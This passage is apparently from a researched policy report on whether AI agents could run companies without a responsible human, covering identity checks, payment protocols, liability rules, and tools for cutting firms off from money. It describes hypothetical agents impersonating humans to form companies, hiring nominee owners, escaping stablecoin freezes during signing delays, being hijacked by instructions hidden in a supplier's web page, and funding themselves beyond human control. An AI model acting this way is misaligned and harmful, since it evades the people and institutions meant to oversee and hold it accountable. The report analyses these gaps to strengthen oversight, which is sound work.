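Meow, a financial technology company that works with Grasshopper Bank, has been more open about what the human has to do. Its chatbot service lets a customer's AI agent form a company and apply for a bank account in one conversation. *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a walkthrough on Meow's website, describes an agent that asked for the type of entity, the state, the name and the beneficial owner. The founder then had to prove his identity on his phone, and the agent did the rest without further prompts.

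*Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026) describes how the agent sends the founder a link to Plaid, a company that verifies identities. The founder photographs a government ID, takes a selfie for Plaid to compare with it, and gives a home address and, for Americans, a Social Security number. Plaid passes the result to the bank, which runs its own checks. The agent receives only the pass or fail result, so it never holds the documents.

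This check is stronger than an emailed photocopy because it makes a stolen passport harder to use. It works less well against a willing nominee like the dock worker, who has a genuine passport and a face that matches it. Crawford writes that the bank reviews foreign founders without an American tax number case by case, and that a passport and an address are enough for most of them. The agent might need the dock worker for only ten minutes with a phone.

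Once a founder has passed Meow's identity check, Meow reuses the verified profile for later companies without asking for new documents or another selfie, so the agent may not need the founder again for its next company. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), by Meow's founder, promotes the idea that every agent can run its own LLC with its own account and card. Each new LLC is a new customer whose owner the bank must identify, but a single check can identify the same person as the owner of dozens of them. With that many companies, it is harder to believe that the owner knows what each one is doing.

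Meow gives an attentive owner ways to stop an agent. By default, agents cannot move money on their own, and the customer can turn off bank transfers or set daily limits. A founder who uses these controls could pass the test of being able to stop the company, but the identity check cannot show whether the person in the selfie will ever look at the controls.

### Field experiments on shell companies and banks

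The best evidence on such checks comes from *Global Shell Games* (2014), for which the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers of corporate service providers, the businesses that form companies for other people. They tested whether providers established their customers' identities, as FATF standards required.

They invented consultants who wanted to set up a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries. The emails asked for confidentiality and inquired which documents the provider would need. The researchers randomly varied who the customer seemed to be and what the email said:

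- In the baseline version, the consultant came from a wealthy country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.
- In a version meant to suggest corruption, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for it and worked in government procurement.
- In a version meant to suggest terrorist financing, the consultant came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.
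- Other versions mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording of the emails. They counted a provider as fully compliant if it asked for certified or notarised identity documents.

Of the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. Providers in tax havens did better than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make providers more likely to follow them, and offering extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. Providers were warier of the customer who might be financing terrorism, and fewer replied to that customer, but overall they responded weakly to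 obvious signs of risk.

The experiment is limited evidence about banks today. The researchers stopped before buying the companies, so some providers might have asked for documents later. They also sent the emails more than a decade ago, and several countries have tightened their rules since. But the method is still worrying. The researchers needed a set of false names and thousands of polite emails, which an AI agent could now produce in an afternoon, and the agent would need to find only one lax provider.

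In a later field experiment, *Banking Bad?*, the same three researchers asked banks around the world for corporate accounts and varied how risky the company looked. The banks were also fairly insensitive to risk. This matters because both American rules and the FATF standard rely on a "risk-based approach", in which banks decide which customers deserve a closer look. An agent-only firm gets extra scrutiny only if the bank notices that it is unusual, and the American ownership form has no question about whether a human makes the company's decisions.

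In a 2022 review, the FATF found that about half of the 120 countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the owners of companies, but that only 9 percent of the countries were identifying them effectively in practice.

### Making a human appear in person

Andres Knobel, a researcher at the Tax Justice Network, wants countries to stop companies without humans before they try to open a bank account. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), he imagines an AI agent told only to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test whether people like its shoes by selling them, and impersonates a human to form a company and open an account. The person who gave the instruction may not know that the company exists.

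Knobel would require every company to involve at least one human, who would be liable when no other human can be held responsible. That person might have to live in the country and prove their identity in person, for example at a police station or bank. Countries could also require a licensed professional to confirm that the person is real, because the professional would risk losing their licence. Knobel would suspend remote company formation until officials can reliably detect faked video.

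He would repeat the check whenever a company changes hands. That would close two gaps in the American rules by preventing an agent from quietly buying an existing company and a founder from withdrawing without a replacement. It would also rule out Bayern's pair of LLCs.

The proposal would be difficult to adopt in Europe because EU law requires member states to let people form private limited companies online, which Knobel notes takes less than two hours in Estonia. It would also inconvenience millions of honest founders to prevent a kind of company that may still be very rare, although he points out that few countries publish enough ownership information for anyone to know how rare it is.

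Requiring applicants to appear in person would make false identities much harder to use, and a residence requirement would exclude the dock worker. The agent could then look for a local replacement. If that person were liable for the heater firm's debts, $300 would no longer be an attractive fee, and they might want to know what the company sells, though someone with no savings would have less reason to ask.

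## How an agent's payment is authorised, disputed and traced to a person

A bank may check a company's owners only once, but the company makes payments every day. Each payment passes through several businesses that could refuse it or ask who is behind it, so people have many more chances to notice that no human is running the heater firm.

### The path of a card payment

Suppose the firm's agent uses a company card to buy $400 worth of thermostats from a supplier's website. The supplier's payment processor passes the card details to the supplier's bank, which sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks that the card is valid, that the firm can cover the $400 and that the purchase does not look like fraud, and it usually approves or declines the payment within seconds. The banks settle the payment over the next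 few days, and the supplier receives slightly less than $400 because the banks and the network take fees.

If the firm disputes the purchase, the issuing bank can start a chargeback, which takes the $400 back from the supplier's bank. That bank then recovers the money from the supplier, who can contest the chargeback with evidence such as a delivery record.

| | Refusing the payment | Reversing it | Asking who is behind it |
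|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank | Can decline the request or block the card | Can start a chargeback | Can question the buyer, its own customer |
| Card network | Can block a card or bar a seller | Decides chargebacks that the banks cannot settle | Can question the two banks, but has no account with the buyer or seller |
| Seller's bank and processor | Can refuse to serve the seller | Cover a successful chargeback if the seller cannot pay | Can question the seller |
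| Seller | Can turn down the order | Can give a refund | Sees a name, an address and a card, and rarely asks for more |

None of them normally learns whether a human or software placed the order. Even a bank that knows an agent was involved may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at an industry conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

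When the heater firm is the seller and has emptied its account, its bank and processor have to refund the customer whose $180 heater never arrives. Processors therefore often hold back part of a new seller's income or ask an owner for a personal guarantee. A guarantee from the dock worker would be worthless, so a careful processor would hold back more money or turn the firm away. A chargeback covers only the purchase, so the customer whose kitchen burned down could recover the price of the heater but not the cost of the kitchen.

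### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, creates a record of what a buyer has allowed an agent to do. It relies on mandates, which are digital documents that someone signs with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and see whether the text has changed since. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds:

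- A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods.
- A payment mandate shows the seller's processor, the card network and whoever supplies the card details that the agent may pay for that basket.

The seller signs its own statement of the basket, and both mandates contain a digital fingerprint of it, so nobody can change the goods or the price afterwards.

If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and approve it on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app. This screen must run on conventional software, not a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. An agent that could alter the screen could show the buyer one price and pay another.

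The process is longer when the buyer is away:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates that set limits, such as thermostats for no more than $400.
2. The user approves the limits on the trusted surface. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. The agent chooses a seller and signs "closed" mandates for one specific basket with its own key.
4. The seller checks the basket against the limits, and the supplier of the card details checks the payment. Either can reject it.
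5. The seller and its processor return signed receipts.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user allowed, what the seller offered and what the agent bought. If the agent paid $4,000 when the limit was $400, somebody failed to check the payment against the limit. If the user had approved purchases of up to $5,000, the seller has good evidence that the same payment was within the limit. AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long anyone must keep the records.

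The chain of signatures does not have to end in a verified human. A seller can accept a mandate because it carries the user's own credential, or because the seller trusts the agent's provider and has it on a list of trusted companies. In the second case, the seller has the provider's assurance that a user agreed. The specification refers throughout to a user who gives informed consent, but it includes no test of whether that user is a natural person. It also does not cover what happens when one agent passes a mandate to another, which could be routine in a firm where one agent plans purchases and another makes them.

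### OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, places the AI platform between the shopper and the seller. OpenAI's *Key concepts* describes how a shopper selects goods in ChatGPT and OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The seller's processor turns the request into a token, which the seller can charge up to the maximum. The seller relies on OpenAI to have recorded the shopper's choice correctly. OpenAI is not the merchant of record (the business formally making the sale), so the seller handles refunds and complaints. Sellers can refuse particular agents or transactions, according to the protocol's website, ACP.

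OpenAI launched the protocol with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. It retired Instant Checkout in March 2026, after only about a dozen merchants on the shop platform Shopify had used it, according to Eco, a payments company. But developers published a new version of the protocol in April.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps shops tell approved agents from unknown bots. The agent signs its messages to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and replaces the card number with a token specific to the agent. Both schemes identify the agent and link it to a cardholder a bank has already checked.

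In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the Singapore payments company Ant International agreed to develop a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). It should help card networks and digital wallets recognise each other's trusted agents, although each will keep its own risk controls. The work also extends to verifying agents in payments between businesses, according to a press release in Thailand Business News, *Mastercard and Ant International Advance Trusted Agentic Commerce in Asia Pacific* (2026).

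Consumers already use agents to pay on a large scale in at least one system. Alipay's AI Pay handled more than 120 million autonomous transactions in one week in February 2026, according to Emerging Payments Association Asia's *Asia Pacific's Payments Industry Moves to Write Global Rulebook* (2026). Agent purchases between companies are at an earlier stage. In May, HSBC and Mastercard ran a pilot for two clients in Singapore. In The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 58 percent of British merchants reported agent transactions, though merchants have few reliable ways to detect them. Only 41 percent were highly confident about the rules on who pays when an agent transaction goes wrong.

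### A $4,000 mistake by a consumer's agent

Suppose an agent told to spend $400 on thermostats orders ten times too many and pays $4,000, and the supplier refuses to take them back. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on whether the buyer is a person or a company and on how the agent paid.

If the buyer is a homeowner who pays from her bank account, Regulation E applies and protects her well against thieves. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, if a thief had spent the $4,000 with her debit card and she reported the theft within two business days of learning of it, she would lose at most $50. If she waited longer, her loss could rise to $500, but only if the thief made further payments that a prompt report would have prevented. If she ignored her bank statement for more than 60 days, she could lose the full amount of any payments the thief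 made after that which the bank could have stopped.

She has much less protection against her own agent. Under the regulation, if a consumer gives someone her card or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper by an American trade group, leaves open whether giving an AI agent access to an account triggers this exception.

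The homeowner would probably fail if she argued that the exception doesn't cover an AI agent. Her argument would be that the exception covers only a "person", which CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, the regulation's text on the federal consumer finance regulator's website, defines as a human or an organisation. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiated it, so if the agent isn't a person, its payment doesn't count as unauthorised. If the person is instead the company that provides the agent, the exception applies because the homeowner gave that company her card details. She also received the thermostats, and a transfer that benefits the consumer is not unauthorised. She would probably bear the whole $4,000, although the bank would have to prove that she authorised the payment.

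An industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) takes a similar view of customers who share their passwords with agents. California regulators, however, are examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

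If the homeowner had used a credit card, Regulation Z would limit her loss from a thief's charges to $50, and the card networks' rules would usually reduce it to zero. But the $50 limit does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". The Consumer Bankers Association says it is "at best, unclear" whether an agent that exceeds its instructions has such authority.

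These protections also depend on the payment rail. The Consumer Bankers Association expects some agents to choose stablecoins and other new rails because they cost less, and Regulation E may not cover payments on those rails.

### The same mistake by a company's agent

If the heater firm's agent makes the $4,000 mistake with a bank transfer, Regulation E does not apply, because it protects only individuals with accounts for personal or household use. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, applies instead. Under section 4A-202, a payment order binds a company that authorised it. The firm gave its agent control of the account, so it bears the $4,000 loss.

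Article 4A can bind the firm to a payment order even if a thief sent it. Banks and their business customers usually agree on a security procedure, such as a one-time code. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the order counts as the firm's own. The firm can still get its money back if it proves that the thief did not get in through its staff or systems. If the bank skipped the procedure, it must refund the $4,000 with interest, as long as the firm objects within a year.

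A firm run by agents would find that proof difficult. Instructions hidden in a supplier's web page could trick the agent into sending $4,000 to the wrong account. The agent would log in normally and enter the correct code, so the bank would see nothing wrong. The fraud would also have come through the firm's own system, so the firm would probably bear the loss.

Company credit cards are an exception to this weaker protection. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* applies Regulation Z's liability limit to business cards, so the firm would lose no more than $50 to a card thief. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an organisation with at least ten employee cards from one issuer can agree to more liability, but a firm without employees might never meet that condition. The $50 limit would not cover the agent's mistakes, because the firm gave the agent authority to use the card. If the firm complained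 that a supplier had charged the wrong amount, the outcome would depend on the card issuer's rules, according to BankersOnline's *Billing Error Claims for Business Card Accounts* (2019).

Making the company pay for its agent's mistakes gives an ordinary owner a good reason to supervise the agent. But the dock worker has invested nothing in the heater firm, so he loses nothing when it wastes $4,000.

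### Banks that block outside agents

Several American banks are restricting AI agents without waiting for clearer rules. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers can still let some outside services read their account information. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents until it has built its own protections. Dunya News reported that Morgan Stanley and the broker Charles Schwab also block them.

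The banks also have a commercial motive. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. If customers' agents started moving this money to accounts that pay interest, paying 3 percent to keep it would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings. The liability problem is still real, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but the motive suggests that banks may be less strict with agents they control or profit from.

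The restrictions would inconvenience an agent-only firm but probably not stop it. They mainly concern consumer accounts, and an agent with a company card can buy things without logging in to the bank. The firm could also use a provider that welcomes agents, such as Meow. Bank of America's idea of human approval would be a much stronger control if every bank applied it to companies, because an agent-only firm would then need a person to approve each transfer.

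### Asia-Pacific work on liability rules

Payment businesses in Asia are trying to agree on rules before governments impose them. In July 2026, Emerging Payments Association Asia, a trade body, set up a working group with HSBC. It found that the region had no agreed standard for deciding who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate, identifying agents across borders or settling disputes over payments that software started.

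Bacudo (2026) reported in November, in *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group*, that the group had since begun a 12-month programme covering Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and South Korea. Mastercard, PayPal, Amazon and J.P. Morgan have joined HSBC and two smaller companies on its advisory committee. The group plans to send recommendations to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in 2027. It aims for compatible rather than identical rules, and joining does not commit a company to accept the result.

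It could draw on Britain's scheme for refunding people who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, in which the victim's payment provider and the fraudster's each pay half of the refund. According to a legal analysis cited by Emerging Payments Association Asia, a similar rule for AI agents could leave providers with significant losses, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. The association's members that would have to pay those refunds have a reason to oppose such a rule. But a provider that had to pay half of each loss would have a reason to find out who was running the heater firm.

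China's payments industry has been faster to set general principles. In August, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a convention for members that offer agent payments, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments* (2026).

### Following a payment back to an agent-only firm

Suppose the heater firm's agent pays a supplier with a stolen card number, and the police want to find the human responsible. If the agent used a signed mandate, the police may be able to trace its key to the company that provides the agent. That company's records may identify the heater firm, whose bank can then give them the dock worker's name. Even if every signature were genuine, the police would still have only the name of the nominee from the account application.

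Payment records therefore link a purchase to a company more reliably than they link the company to a responsible human. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* says that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

The records could still lead investigators to the agent's provider, which the bank's file does not identify. The provider is usually a company whose staff may be able to hand over logs and switch the agent off, even if the dock worker knew nothing. This would not work if the heater firm ran a freely downloadable model on a rented server, because the firm would then be its own provider. A shop or card network could close this gap by accepting only agents from providers it knows.

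Expiry dates could do more to keep a human involved. AP2 recommends, but does not require, that an open mandate last no longer than the agent needs for its task. If banks insisted that a verified human renew a company's mandates every week, a firm whose owner had lost interest would soon be unable to pay by this route. An agent could pay the dock worker a little more to approve each renewal on his phone, but he would see what the firm was buying and could stop further spending by refusing the next renewal.

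## Cutting a company off from money

Other businesses and courts can cut off the heater firm's money even if nobody can find a responsible human behind the firm. The firm's bank can close its account, a judge can freeze the account, and a stablecoin issuer can make the firm's tokens unusable. Losing access to the money may also lead a human to come forward, because somebody has to ask for it back.

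### Who decides, how fast, and how to appeal

| | Who decides | How fast | How the company can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | The company's bank | Often a few weeks' notice, but at once if the bank suspects fraud | It can complain to the bank or a regulator, but it has no general right to an account in the United States |
| Ending card processing | The seller's bank or processor, sometimes under pressure from a card network | Between a day and a few weeks | It can ask the bank or processor to reconsider |
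| Sanctions | In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | At once | It can petition OFAC and then sue, which may take years |
| Court-ordered freeze | A judge, when a regulator, prosecutor or creditor asks for one | Hours or days, sometimes before the company hears of it | It gets a hearing, usually within weeks, and can appeal to a higher court |
| Freezing stablecoins | The issuer, alone or at the request of police or a court | Minutes or hours | It can ask the issuer or the authority behind the freeze to lift it, or sue |

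Banks and processors can act on suspicion and rarely have to explain themselves. If a bank reports a customer to the government as suspicious, the law forbids it to tell the customer. A processor that drops a seller for fraud or excessive chargebacks normally adds the seller and its owners to a list that Mastercard runs. Other banks check the list before accepting a seller, and entries stay on it for five years. If the heater firm were listed, its agent would have to replace the dock worker as well as the company.

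Courts give a company the most protection, but they can be slow to help its victims. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze a defendant's money just to make sure it can pay damages later. The customer whose kitchen burned down might win the case but find the firm's account empty, unless state law allowed an earlier freeze. A regulator that sues over fraud can usually get a freeze sooner.

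OFAC's sanctions are the broadest measure, because everyone in the United States must stop dealing with the target. But OFAC uses them against foreign threats such as terrorists and hostile governments, so it is unlikely to sanction a company just for selling dangerous heaters.

### The banks behind spam

The best evidence that a few intermediaries can stop a trade comes from online shops that advertised counterfeit medicines, watches and software through spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced everything these shops needed to make a sale. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the shops and worked out which larger sales network ran each one. Then they placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the money.

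Researchers got payment details for 76 test purchases, and only 13 banks had handled them. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. The 95 percent figure assumes that all the shops in a network used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

The shops could easily replace most of what they used. A new web address cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk, and a server from a host that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. But a new account for card payments took days or weeks to open, and Levchenko and colleagues found no provider that would open one in under five days. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many networks changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

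The 2011 study could show only that the banks were a bottleneck. Soon afterwards, companies whose brands the shops were copying began to complain to the card networks, which allowed McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, to measure what happened when sellers lost their accounts. They followed 40 networks, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, and completed 429 orders over two years. For each seller's account that stopped appearing in their purchases, they checked where the next payment went:

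| | After a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used another account at the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| The seller moved to a different bank | 69% | 46% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

The complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks, but the difference in how many stopped selling is too small to show much, and the complaints were not assigned at random. Changing banks was still expensive, because a bank that closed an account could keep the income it had withheld to cover refunds, in many cases more than $1 million.

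Complaints did more damage to the software sellers. One large software company targeted every network and every new account the networks opened. After 6 of the 16 accounts it complained about had closed, no further purchase succeeded. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the networks selling such software had shut down. The medicine sellers faced less persistent complaints, and most kept trading. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises a seller's costs, but that driving sellers out takes sustained effort.

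The sellers also adapted. Some telephoned new customers or demanded a driving licence to screen out investigators, although one marketer complained that this drove away nearly all his new customers. Two software networks stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept their banks. In 2010 close to 90 percent of medicine sales carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70 percent carried a false one, such as groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Some sellers tried bitcoin, but it did not work.

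*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that interfering with payments to services that knock websites offline for a fee similarly made it harder and riskier for those services to collect money.

The heater firm also sells to consumers who pay by card, so losing its processor would hurt it in the same way. Its agent could fill in applications for new accounts much faster than a spammer, especially with a service like Meow that reuses an owner's identity check. But the agent could not shorten the bank's review or recover the money the old bank had kept. To keep the firm cut off, somebody would also have to go on buying heaters and complaining, as the software company did.

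### WikiLeaks, Operation Choke Point and the fair banking order

The same power works against people who have broken no law. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America stopped handling donations to it without any court ordering them to. WikiLeaks later said that it had lost 95 percent of its revenue. Its payment partner in Iceland sued the local card processor and won, but Iceland's Supreme Court did not uphold the ruling until April 2013, almost two years after WikiLeaks had begun accepting bitcoin.

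In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks and payment processors that served merchants it suspected of fraud. As in the spam studies, pressure on a few banks could affect many sellers. But payday lenders and gun dealers, whose businesses were legal, complained that banks were dropping them to avoid trouble. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of risky merchants that included both ammunition sellers and Ponzi schemes. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the programme was over.

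President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, forbids banks to refuse customers because of their politics, their religion or a lawful business that the bank dislikes for political reasons. It also directs regulators to remove from their guidance "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule to stop their examiners from criticising banks over reputation risk. In December the Comptroller's office published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to lawful industries, such as oil and firearms, between 2020 and 2023.

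The order could make it harder for banks to refuse all companies run by AI agents. Using software to run a company is generally lawful, so an owner might argue that the bank refused out of political hostility to AI. The bank could still refuse a company that named no human under the ownership rule, but it would need better evidence to refuse one that named the dock worker.

### Wallets controlled by software

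Closing an account works only if a third party, such as a bank, holds the company's money. No third party holds the tokens in a blockchain wallet. Anyone who has the wallet's secret key can move them, and software can create a key in a fraction of a second without an identity check.

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer wallets that run on smart contracts and can enforce rules, such as a spending limit or an expiry date for the agent's access. An attentive owner can use these rules to keep some control, but owners do not have to set any. The technical standards are also immature. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents are final.

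The most widely used system for agents to pay from such wallets is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's technical standards have long included but websites hardly used. If the heater firm's agent wants weather data to forecast demand, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server.
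2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, such as one cent.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount with its wallet's key and repeats the request.
4. A business called a facilitator checks the signature, sends the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server delivers the data.

Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* that more than 87 percent of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, were for less than 10 cents. Card payments would be impractical for such small amounts, because a processor such as Stripe typically charges 30 cents plus 2.9 percent. Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google have joined the foundation that looks after the x402 protocol.

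No human approves the payment at any step. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, explains that this leaves no natural place for a confirmation screen or a review. Agents can declare their owners in public registries, but few do, and nobody verifies the declarations. The payments are too small to trigger most alarms based on value, and too numerous for alarms based on payment frequency to work.

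An agent blocked by its facilitator could probably replace it as easily as the spammers replaced their servers, because anyone can set up another without permission. The agent can also skip x402 and send tokens directly to a supplier. Both options make facilitators a weaker bottleneck than their small number suggests. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified only 30 on Base, one of which dominates.

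### How much agents really pay

By the third quarter of 2026, agents and other software had made more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, according to figures Grigera Naón reports from the analysis company Chainalysis. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

These counts greatly exaggerate the trade. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, made between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from and whether it flowed back there. About 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64 percent moved between wallets that appeared to be linked. Because facilitators pay the network fees, sellers can inflate their numbers almost for free. Reproducing the entire count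 would cost about $356,000.

The researchers could confirm only that $188,000 reached a service they could name, but up to $20.3 million may not have been manufactured. The gap is wide because the blockchain does not record who controls a wallet, which would hamper a police investigation just as much.

Hodge tried to distinguish payments by agents from payments by ordinary scripts, which leave identical records. He removed suspicious flows from $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over more than a year, appeared to come from agents. His test may miss agents that buy from only one service, because it treats repeated payments of the same amount as a sign of a script.

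Recent monthly figures are small too. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.6 million payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049. That is about six times what Andon Labs put in the bank account for Luna's one shop. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the adjusted total since x402 began at about $15 million. Agents can already pay without a bank, but few companies could cover their costs from this trade today.

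### Freezing a stablecoin

Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the value paid through x402 was in USDC, a dollar stablecoin that the American company Circle issues. Circle's terms let it block an address, which freezes the USDC held there. Tether can do the same with its stablecoin, USDT. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026).

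Issuers often use their power to freeze stablecoins. The data company Bitquery counted 246 freezes by Tether in 2020, 4,166 in 2025 and 3,061 in 2026 up to 12 August. The security company BlockSec puts the amount of USDT, Tether's stablecoin, frozen in 2025 at $1.26 billion. After hackers robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, Tether and Circle froze about $2.3 billion within hours (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). Some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers.

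An agent could move its money out before a Tether freeze takes effect. Several Tether staff must sign each freeze, and anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal before the last signature. BlockSec studied 8,310 freezes between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of them, the owner moved money out during this delay, for a total of $215.5 million. The median escape began 77 minutes after the proposal. An agent that watched for its own address could react within seconds, so the proportion of freezes that owners escape might rise unless Tether fixes this weakness.

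An innocent owner has a harder time challenging a freeze. The law firm EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* explains that the owner must first find out whether Tether acted alone, for the police or because of sanctions, and often gets little information. Delay is dangerous because Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025. After destroying tokens, it can issue replacements to the authorities, giving them custody of the money. An agent-only firm would probably need someone, such as a lawyer, to argue its case and explain whose money it was.

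The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires issuers of payment stablecoins to hold full reserves and to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order that is open to review or appeal. It takes effect by January 2027. The act also brings issuers under the anti-money-laundering laws, so they must identify the customers who buy tokens from them, but it doesn't require them to identify everyone who later receives those tokens from another wallet. Circle could therefore freeze the heater firm's wallet without knowing that the firm existed.

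### Tornado Cash and tokens nobody can freeze

The firm could avoid Circle and Tether by holding bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer. A court could order a human owner to hand over the key, but it could not order anyone to block the tokens. The tokens might fall sharply in value before the firm paid its suppliers, and the firm would face identity checks again if it sold them for dollars on a regulated exchange.

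Tornado Cash shows how hard it can be to act against software without an owner. It is a set of smart contracts that pools people's cryptocurrency and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. North Korean hackers used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. OFAC sanctioned it in 2022, after its developers had given up the ability to change or stop the central contracts, and six users sued over the sanctions.

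In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had exceeded its powers. The statute let OFAC block the "property" of foreign people and organisations. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using these contracts, and the North Koreans could still use them after the sanctions, so the court concluded that the contracts were not property. It left it to Congress to change the law, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

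The ruling would not protect the heater firm, which is a legal person with its own property. Even Bayern's memberless LLC would own its hardware and tokens, so a court could order someone to seize them. The ruling matters more for an agent that abandoned its company and kept its money in contracts that nobody controls. But someone would still own the agent's server and could switch it off.

People who write such software can also be held personally responsible for it. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Prosecutors could find Storm because he had worked under his own name, which a more careful founder might avoid.

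### Computing power, electricity and labour

A company with a full wallet still needs suppliers. It must rent servers from someone who has to pay for electricity, and the heater company also needs a factory, a warehouse and people to pack boxes. Most of these suppliers want to be paid in dollars through a bank, so a company that lost its bank and its payment processor might soon be unable to operate.

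*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a design that would let agents avoid this dependence. Owners of computer chips would list their spare capacity on a blockchain, and agents would bid for it from their own wallets. Smart meters would let agents buy power directly from producers. Agents would pay for both with cryptocurrency they had earned, and so keep running without a human financial intermediary. Xu offers no evidence that an agent has supported itself this way.

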